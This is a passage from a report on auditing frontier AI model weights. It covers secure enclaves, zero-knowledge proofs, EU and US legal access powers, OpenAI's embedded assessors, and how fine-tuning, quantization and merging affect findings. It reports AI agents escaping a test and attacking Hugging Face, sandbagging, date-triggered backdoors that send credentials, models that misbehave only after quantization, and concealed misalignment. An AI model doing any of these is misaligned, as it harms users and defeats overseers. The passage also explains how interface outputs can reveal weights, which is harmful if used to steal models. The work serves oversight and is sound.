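A provider can instead offer an interface through which the auditor requests activations, gradients or calculations on the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) gives the National Deep Inference Fabric and NNsight as examples of existing tools for examining large models in depth. The auditor can follow up a strange result without waiting for someone to approve new code. But an interface supports only the kinds of request its designers planned for. OpenMined points out that if every auditor asks for something different, the provider will constantly need engineers to extend it.

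The main danger is that the answers reveal the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that this could happen if an interface returns the products of weights and activations. For example, two inputs are enough to reveal a matrix with the rows (2, 0) and (1, −1). The input (1, 0) produces (2, 1), the matrix's first column, and the input (0, 1) produces (0, −1), the second.

An attacker who can't choose the inputs to a layer can still do this by recording enough of them. If the columns of X are the recorded inputs and the columns of Y are the corresponding outputs, then Y = WX, and so

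W = YX⁻¹,

provided that the inputs are independent and there are as many as W has columns. For a matrix with 12,288 columns, the values for 12,288 tokens could be enough, which is roughly 9,000 words of text. Rounding would make the recovered weights approximate, but they might still be good enough to use.

Keeping the weights on the provider's servers is therefore not sufficient for security. Charnock and colleagues note that even token probabilities, which many people would consider harmless, can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. Casper and colleagues add that keeping the weights there isn't strictly necessary either, since showing an auditor a small subset of them is unlikely to do much harm. They suggest letting providers object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate the dispute.

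The provider can also limit the number of requests or add random noise to the answers, but noise makes a measurement less reliable. For example, if a model passes with a score below 0.70 and the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, a model with a true score of 0.65 would fail about 16% of the time. Both auditors and attackers could remove the noise by averaging repeated answers.

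The auditor must also trust that the interface is connected to the deployed model and returns genuine values. The auditor can compare the interface's ordinary answers with those that customers receive, although it is hard to tell close variants of a model apart this way.

### Working on site

On-site auditors use computers the provider controls and can examine whatever the provider lets them open. Casper and colleagues compare on-site auditing with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 expert inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Embedding evaluators is a form of on-site auditing.

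US government data centres use a strict version of this arrangement. According to OpenMined, approved researchers enter without electronic devices, analyse sensitive data on a secure computer, and leave without their results. An employee later reviews their code, runs it and sends them the output. This protects the data well, but the researchers depend on the employee for the final answer. A model auditor would do better to compute the hash and the measurement in person, using software whose source code they have checked, and to see both results before leaving.

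The sheer size of a frontier model makes it hard to steal this way. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. If the provider limits the room's outgoing connection to 10 kilobytes per second, sending them out would take more than six years. (Limits of this kind are useful for remote audits as well, and Tlaie and Farrell recommend them there.)

It is harder to stop people from sharing what they remember. Auditors who work for several companies could reveal one company's training methods to another, even unintentionally. Providers can respond with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and rules on conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that a provider's own employees may be the greater risk, because rival companies regularly try to hire them. Tlaie and Farrell add that legal safeguards shouldn't weaken protection for whistleblowers.

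On-site work costs money for secure rooms, travel and supervision. It also takes time just before a release, when the provider's staff are presumably busiest. Tlaie and Farrell still consider it the best option for security, but they question whether it can work across borders, because governments may suspect foreign inspectors of espionage and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. For now, they recommend voluntary visits.

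### Secure enclaves

The trusted execution environments that let customers check which weights a server has loaded can also keep an auditor and a provider from seeing each other's secrets. OpenMined calls a processor with this feature a secure enclave. The manufacturer builds a private key that nobody else knows into the chip, so data encrypted for that chip can't be read anywhere else.

An auditor and a provider could agree on a program to run in a secure enclave and use attestation to check that the enclave is running it. The provider would then send in the encrypted weights, and the auditor would send in an encrypted detector. The program would apply the detector to the weights and release only a pass or a fail. The provider never sees the detector, and each run reveals at most one bit about the weights, so even a malicious detector couldn't extract much. The provider could still learn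 about the detector from repeated attempts, so the two sides should agree on a limit.

Organisations have begun to use enclaves for behavioural tests. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports a small pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, which used only public material, including GPT-2. The pilot showed that some security and usability features were still missing, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions, with OpenMined, Singapore's AI safety institute and two other partners. The website of NIST, the US standards institute, also describes a collaboration with OpenMined on private evaluations. The arrangement used to protect the evaluators' questions in the DeepMind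 test could also protect a weight detector.

In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell wrote that nobody knew whether secure enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. Cai and colleagues showed that an enclave on one processor can, with a modest slowdown, using a Llama model with 8 billion weights. A frontier model is harder because it runs on many processors, and the links between them need protection too. A measurement that only reads the weights avoids most of this difficulty, since the enclave can decrypt and process one matrix at a time. Charnock and colleagues note that all the parties still have to be online at the same time.

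The auditor and the provider must both trust the chip's manufacturer and the program they agreed to run. A bug in that program could expose either side's secrets. Tlaie and Farrell also warn that attackers with the resources of a state might infer secrets from a chip's power use or timing. Running the program in an enclave doesn't show that the weights it received are the ones customers use, so the auditor needs to compare the hash of those weights with one attested by the machines that serve the model.

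### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a weight audit, the provider would first publish a commitment to its weights, which, like a hash, fixes the weights without disclosing them. The provider would then run an agreed measurement and prove that the result, such as a TRACE score of 0.31, came from running that measurement on the committed weights. The auditor could check the proof without trusting the provider's staff or a chip manufacturer.

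Some results are easier to check than to find. To show that ΔW has a direction v with strength σ and output direction u, the provider needs to prove only that

ΔWv = σu and ΔWᵀu = σv.

This takes a few matrix-vector multiplications, whereas finding the directions takes a full SVD. Proving that no other direction is stronger requires more work.

Producing a proof generally takes far more computation than the calculation it covers. If it took a thousand times as much, proving the seven-hour SVD of a trillion weights would take nearly ten months on the same processor, though a provider could split the work across many processors. Tlaie and Farrell say it is not yet clear whether existing proposals can scale to the largest language models. Charnock and colleagues expect that privacy tools will need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them. Homomorphic encryption, which would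 let an auditor compute on encrypted weights, is even further off, and Tlaie and Farrell consider it far from ready for modern language models.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how OpenMined combines zero-knowledge proofs with enclaves and other privacy techniques. Combining proofs and enclaves makes sense for weight audits because each addresses a problem the other doesn't. A proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the result, but in the simplest version the provider must know the measurement to run it, so the provider can prepare its model in advance. An enclave can hide the measurement from the provider. The proof also applies only to the committed weights, and a provider could commit to a sound model while serving a different one. To rule this out, the provider would have to either prove that every answer came from the committed weights, which would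 take an enormous amount of computation, or serve the model on attested hardware.

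## Who can obtain access to weights today, by law or by agreement

An enclave or a secure room makes it safer for a provider to share its weights, but the provider can still refuse. Since August 2026, a regulator in the European Union (EU) has been able to fine a provider for refusing. In the United States, outside auditors still depend mostly on the access companies agree to give.

### What the European Commission can demand

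The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises their providers through its AI Office. Under Article 92 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 92*), the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the information the provider has supplied is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

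For these evaluations, Article 92 lets the Commission request access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It doesn't mention weights. They appear in a more detailed set of rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Article 2(2) of this regulation lists the kinds of access the Commission may request:

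- APIs and internal access
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs

The access may include every level that the provider gives its own employees.

This list covers most of what a weight audit needs. With access to the hosting infrastructure, evaluators could check that the weights they measured are the ones customers are using. Inspecting the system's state would let them read activations. If the provider's employees can fine-tune the model, the evaluators could ask to do so too. Fine-tuning exposed the sandbagging model that Taylor and colleagues' blue team had missed.

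An implementing regulation is only supposed to fill in the details of a law, but a provider who objected that this one goes further than the Act would seem to have a weak argument, because Article 92 gives source code merely as an example of a broader category. The provider could argue more strongly that the Commission doesn't need the weights in a particular case. Access has to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and queries alone are often enough, as they were for Liu and Yang's clinical networks. The Commission would have a better case if it were looking for a hidden trigger.

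The Commission's decision requesting access has to specify the components, technical means, conditions and time limit. If it names only the deployed checkpoint, the evaluators may not get the base model they need to compute ΔW. The regulation entitles the Commission to "all the elements" of the model concerned that the evaluation requires. A base model arguably qualifies, but listing it and any intermediate checkpoints by name would be safer. For TRACE, the Commission would also need permission to fine-tune the base model.

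Under Article 2(3), the Commission may require the provider to switch off logging that could record what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This helps keep the detector secret from the provider. But the provider also uses logs to notice when someone is stealing weights, so it would be reasonable to switch off only the logging of the evaluators' code and results, and to keep monitoring how much data leaves the building.

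The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, select other experts from a standing list, or hire them under its procurement rules. The experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain suitable security throughout the appointment. The provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert's independence or qualifications, but the Commission decides.

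### From an evaluation to a restriction or a fine

Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It can ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If the provider offers suitable commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding instead.

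A confirmed backdoor in a widely used model would probably meet this standard, since evaluators could demonstrate the harmful behaviour on the original model. A high score on a weight measurement alone probably wouldn't, because the provider's lawyers could reasonably ask how often the method gives false positives.

Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the Commission take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it has found an infringement on a first examination of the evidence. A weight measurement could support the claim of urgency, but unusual weights aren't an infringement in themselves. The Commission would have to connect the measurement to one of the provider's obligations, such as assessing and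 mitigating the model's systemic risks.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for refusing access, and Article 92 requires every request for access to mention the possible fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

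Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider has a right to receive every document that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts working for the provider can normally see the Commission's file without those redactions. Internal documents of the Commission and the Scientific Panel are exempt from disclosure.

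These rights make it hard to keep a detector secret for long. The Commission can hide a new method from the provider during an evaluation by having the logs switched off. But if it fines the provider for a dangerous behaviour found with that method, the provider will need to know enough about the method to contest the result, and could then train its next model to evade the method. It would help if the evaluators used the secret method only to find the behaviour, then based the case on a demonstration that anyone can repeat.

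The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, and each request for access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. By then, the provider may have replaced the model several times. Evaluators should therefore record the hash of the weights they measured, and the Commission should ask the provider to keep that checkpoint.

### How the Commission has used these powers

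The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the regulation that mentions weights entered into force eight days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission already had occasion to use these powers. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the model hub Hugging Face, and Anthropic then found three cases of its own models entering other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

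The Commission's first steps were much milder. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the investigation consisted of requests for information about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring, and that the Commission had found no infringement. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations may follow.

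By then, the Commission had not announced a request for anyone's weights, which isn't surprising given its questions. Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. She said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learnt of some cases from the press. Server logs and company records can help answer such questions, but a model's weights contain no record of what it did after training.

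It is also unclear whether the Commission could demand the weights of a model that is still being tested. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some legal experts think this exemption covers the summer's incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who disagrees, saying that the rules don't apply during testing but begin to apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. If the courts accept this, the Commission could examine an unreleased model that has done so, but not one that has stayed in the test environment, even though a weight audit would be most useful before release.

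### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to having independent outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, alongside their own tests. A provider doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the provider has searched properly for qualified evaluators and found none.

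The Code calls for adequate access and time for evaluations, and gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most of them. Access can include activations, gradients and token scores, as well as versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. After release, providers commit to giving independent evaluators free access to the most capable version. They can give it through an API, on site, on hardware they supply, or by letting anyone download the weights.

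An API is one of these options, so a provider can keep this last commitment without letting any outsider run calculations on its weights. But the Code makes it harder for a provider to claim that nobody outside the company could test its model. In its first round of questions to the largest providers, the Commission asked how they had used outside experts, which Virkkunen described as an obligation under the Act.

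### Access in the United States

In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which proposes a power over weights like the one in the EU. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced systems to give the department their code, training data and weights on request. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its system. The bill names weights in its main text, so a company couldn't raise the objection it might raise in Europe.

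Federal testing currently relies on agreements with companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, evaluates models that providers choose to submit. Its predecessor announced the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They were to give it access to major new models before and after release, but the announcement didn't mention weights.

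The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. According to ITPro, OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could meet that commitment by letting assessors inspect its monitoring and security procedures, without giving them access to a model's weights.

California, where many of these companies are based, has two laws on auditors, but neither makes audits compulsory, so a company can still refuse an auditor who meets every requirement.

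A lawsuit is another possible route to the weights. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Each side in an American civil case can demand relevant evidence from the other, which could in principle include checkpoints. The state would have to explain why it needed them, and the court would weigh that need against OpenAI's trade secrets. As with the Commission's questions, logs and internal messages would probably be more useful than checkpoints for showing what happened and who knew about it.

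### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. Earlier that summer, outsiders had studied the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI, but only briefly.

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, took part in that investigation. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' analyses often left out important details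 or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

Six days would limit a weight audit too. An auditor could decompose a frontier model's weight change in that time, but training the reference models for TRACE and much of the work of confirming any findings would probably take longer.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for long-term access. Outside evaluators have usually tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. A model can also cause harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by trying to corrupt the training of its successor. Some risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs.

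These arguments support giving auditors intermediate checkpoints, which some weight measurements also require. But an auditor can't learn from checkpoints whether a company's staff respond to alarms, so an embedded evaluator also needs access to people and records.

### What OpenAI's four assessors may examine

The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 give each of the four assessors a different task and different access:

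| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, queries to intermediate checkpoints, relevant code and data, results of training runs |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Sampling from checkpoints of that run, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
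| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside the company, with their raw written reasoning, plus transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitor training runs, trace unwanted behaviour and improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, including internal signals during training |

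Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks from early December, and both sides intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027. METR's first phase covers a single training run. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a second, broader METR assessment of its monitoring, but the two organizations haven't settled the scope.

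The programme appears to let assessors query OpenAI's model checkpoints but not measure their weights. OpenAI's general description lists "model checkpoints" among the resources that assessors may receive. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may send queries to intermediate checkpoints and that METR may sample from them (have them generate text). In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, such access belongs to the lowest level, AL1, although the assessors will see much more internal information than that level includes.

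Goodfire's work is closest to a weight audit. IT之家 describes the work as "model forensics", in which researchers analyse a model's internal computations during training to catch problems that ordinary monitoring might miss. Goodfire has published methods that work directly on weights, so its staff may well use them at OpenAI. But the signals recorded during training could be activations, gradients, weights or all three, and OpenAI doesn't specify which.

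To measure weights, Apollo and METR would need only a little more access than they have now. If they can query two checkpoints from the same run, OpenAI could let them submit a program that subtracts one checkpoint's weights from the other's and returns a few summary numbers. The assessors could use these numbers to find the stage of training at which the weights moved most towards a known bad trait, and so decide which transcripts to read first.

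### Who may withhold or redact information

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it might reflect badly on OpenAI. It may still refuse for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. A provider could cite any of these to refuse access to weights, and security would often be a fair reason. Whether the assessor could still measure the weights would then depend largely on whether the provider offered an alternative, such as running the assessor's code itself.

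Apollo will publish two reports. According to thezvi, a newsletter that reproduces many of the terms, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

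Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar rules in unusual detail. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI, even if it finds signs of deliberate sabotage.

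The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that Transluce can't resolve with the company's staff or executives. None of the published terms gives an assessor the power to stop a release, but OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay one until safety concerns were addressed. A serious finding from Transluce could therefore delay a release, but only if the committee decided to act on it.

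The public may also have to wait to hear of a problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay is normal for software vulnerabilities, where early publication helps attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding about how a company trains its models, because attackers can't do much with it and other developers might learn from it.

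If assessors measure weights, they should at least publish the hash of each checkpoint they examined. A hash reveals nothing about the weights, so a provider would have little reason to redact it.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

The main complaint is that OpenAI promised more than this. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. Von Arx argues that unplanned conversations matter because employees can point out what outsiders have missed.

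Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that during his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised them employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed Balesni and two other researchers, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. All three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more cautious about what they tell an assessor.

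The assessments are also narrow. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's work will be less extensive than METR proposed in October, when it asked for the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies and commitments, as thezvi points out.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

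This is a reasonable defence of starting with a pilot. Six weeks of restricted access is more than most outside evaluators have had, and the right to report refusals should help the public judge how much the restrictions matter. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier. OpenAI knows what access its employees have, so it didn't need an industry standard to define "employee-like" access.

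The assessors' independence is a separate concern. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the costs of computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire's management preferred to stay independent and sell its technology to several AI developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

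Under the EU's rules, the Commission must consider such ties when it chooses its own experts, including shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts the expert has had with the provider or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. Goodfire's work for OpenAI would count, and so would Anthropic's investment in Goodfire if the Commission treated it as shared ownership. Apollo's earlier joint research with OpenAI might also count. These ties wouldn't automatically disqualify an expert. That is probably necessary, because few people outside the companies know how to examine a frontier model's internals, and many of them have worked with at least one provider.

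## What updates, fine-tuning and compression do to an audit's findings

OpenAI could well replace the models its assessors are examining before their reports come out. When a model changes, anyone relying on an audit of it has to work out which findings still apply, and that depends mainly on the kind of change.

| Change | Hash of the audited weights | Weight difference (ΔW) | Earlier findings that still hold |
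|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions, tools or filters | Same | Zero | Everything computed from the weights alone |
| Added adapter | Same for the base model, and the adapter has its own | The adapter contains it | Findings about the base model on its own |
| Quantization | Different | Easy to compute, and mostly rounding error | Descent |
| Continued training | Different | Easy to compute from the audited checkpoint | Descent |
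| Merging | Different | Easy to compute for parents with the same architecture | Usually descent |
| Distillation into a new model | Different | Usually meaningless | None |

### Changes that leave the audited weights alone

A provider can rewrite a model's instructions, connect it to new tools or remove a filter without changing its weights. The hash still matches and any measurement of the weights gives the same result, but the risk can change a great deal. For example, the models that Pallakonda and colleagues poisoned send credentials to an attacker when the system date is in 2026. If a service didn't tell such a model the date, the backdoor would probably stay inactive. Adding the date to the model's instructions could then activate it for every user.

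New tools also affect how much harm a hidden behaviour can do. A model that can only chat can't send credentials to anyone, so approving it for chat doesn't cover using it as an agent with access to email. Monitors such as WeightWatch also need recalibrating when a model is given new instructions, because those instructions become part of every input.

When someone adds an adapter, the auditor can check the base model's hash and screen the adapter separately. However, components that pass separately can still fail in combination. Suppose a unit in the model triggers an unwanted behaviour when its input exceeds 1. On some prompt, the base model contributes 0.4 to that input, one adapter adds 0.4 and another adds 0.5. The total stays below 1 with either adapter alone but reaches 1.3 with both. A service that lets users switch ten adapters on and off has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations.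 An approval should therefore name the combination that the auditor examined.

### Rounding, retraining and merging

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. If these values are 0.1 apart, 0.23 becomes 0.2, and no weight moves by more than 0.05. Such small shifts can still alter a repair. Suppose a provider repaired a fault partly by moving a weight from 0.23 to 0.21. Both values round to 0.2, so quantization would undo that part of the repair. If the repair had instead moved the weight from 0.24 to 0.26, quantization would enlarge the change from 0.02 to 0.1. Real repairs usually involve many weights, and the auditor has to test the quantized model to learn whether a repair still works.

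An auditor can often confirm that a quantized copy was made from the audited file. If the provider used a published procedure that always gives the same result, the auditor can run it on the audited file and compare the hash of the output with the hash of the copy. A match shows that nobody altered the weights in any other way, but not that the copy behaves like the original.

Continued training changes the weights less predictably, so the auditor can't assume that any finding about behaviour still holds, favourable or not.

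Small updates can also add up. If ten updates each change the weights by 0.1 in the same direction, the total change is 1. If all ten are at right angles to each other, the total is only about 0.32 (0.1 × √10). A provider who compares each release only with the one before would see ten small changes in both cases. The auditor should subtract the last audited checkpoint from each new release, so the provider must keep that checkpoint. Other evaluators also need continued access to a superseded model to replicate the original results, according to Charnock and colleagues.

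Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. If two models fine-tuned from the same base have weight differences ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, their average differs from the base by ½ΔW₁ + ½ΔW₂. If one of them has a backdoor, averaging halves the weight changes that produce it and mixes them with changes from the other model. The backdoor may or may not still work, and a screen calibrated on ordinary backdoored adapters could miss it. Merging two clean models doesn't guarantee a clean result, for the same reason that combining two clean adapters doesn't.

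### Distillation into a new model

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). If the student starts from its own random weights, the difference between the two models' weights is meaningless, and if their architectures differ, it may be impossible to compute. No finding from the teacher's weights carries over, so the student needs its own audit.

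An audit of the teacher can still suggest what to look for in the student. If the teacher flatters its users, the answers used to train the student will probably contain flattery, and the student could learn it from them. A backdoor is less likely to carry over if none of those answers are responses to its trigger.

Reading the answers a model was trained on might not reveal every problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments in which training on harmless or unrelated data made a model misbehave.

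### A small update with broad effects

Those experiments are examples of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Emergent misalignment is the clearest evidence that a small update can invalidate an audit. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for humanity to be eradicated.

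*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to unrelated questions in general, because it comes from a broader set.

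A control experiment presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, which seems to depend more on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. An auditor who scanned the training data for insecure code would flag both datasets, although only one of them makes a model broadly misaligned.

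A quick check of the updated model could easily miss the misalignment. If each answer had an independent 6% chance of being misaligned, an auditor who read ten answers would see no misaligned ones 54% of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment was broad but more concentrated in certain questions, and that the original model's activations on a question could help predict how well aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. Auditors might use these activations to choose which questions to ask after an update.

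Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in models of various families and sizes. They have used incorrect advice on many subjects, reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating, and even data about aesthetic preferences. Training an adapter of rank 1, the smallest kind, is enough to cause it.

Most of these studies report a single rate of misaligned answers, which Domingues and colleagues argue is a poor measure. The rate often depends on a few dozen questions or fewer, and on which language model grades the answers. It also depends on the cut-off score, usually 30 out of 100, so an answer that scores 29 counts as misaligned but one that scores 31 doesn't. A model that has only become less competent can also look misaligned.

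Their benchmark, EMERGE, uses 3,202 test items to test separately for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. For each fine-tuned model, it leaves out items on the subject of the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice would be expected to give more of it. It also measures whether the model has lost ability or coherence.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misalignment. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning in general, or the test questions, caused the effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had become worse. A provider that tracked only the overall rate could therefore miss a large rise in deception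 if another behaviour improved. (They fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance.)

Such broad effects may occur because the training strengthens something the model already contains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the activations that existed before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of harmful training have in common. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4%.

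Removing the same directions from the weight updates left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.6%. Other changes to the weights can apparently have the same effect on the activations. Comparisons with "evil" weight vectors have identified most updates of this kind, but an auditor who approves an update because it avoids a known bad direction may still approve a harmful one.

### Behaviour that appears only after a later change

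Emergent misalignment appears right after the harmful fine-tuning, so an auditor can at least look for it in the resulting model. Researchers have also built models that pass inspection and misbehave only after someone fine-tunes or quantizes them. Even a perfect test of the original model's behaviour would find nothing wrong, because the original behaves well. An attacker could upload such a model to a hub, expecting many users to quantize it to run on cheaper hardware.

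The auditor therefore has to examine the version that people will use. This is practical for quantization, because most users choose from a few common formats and the auditor can make and test a copy in each. Auditors can't test every possible fine-tune, because there is no limit to the data that people might use. They could try a few ordinary fine-tunes as a stress test, but a good result would cover only those. Anyone who fine-tunes the model has to test the result themselves.

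Repairing a model can also hide a problem instead of removing it. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which some treatments for emergent misalignment only concealed it. The treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained certain contextual cues. A provider that fixes a fault found in an audit should therefore have the model audited again, using other tests as well as the one that revealed the fault.

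### The EU's compute rule for modified models

EU law decides who is responsible for a modified model partly by how much computation the modification took. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing that risk throughout its lifecycle, however small each update is.

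Any other person or company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator suggested in the guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

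For many language models, the guidelines estimate the training computation as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

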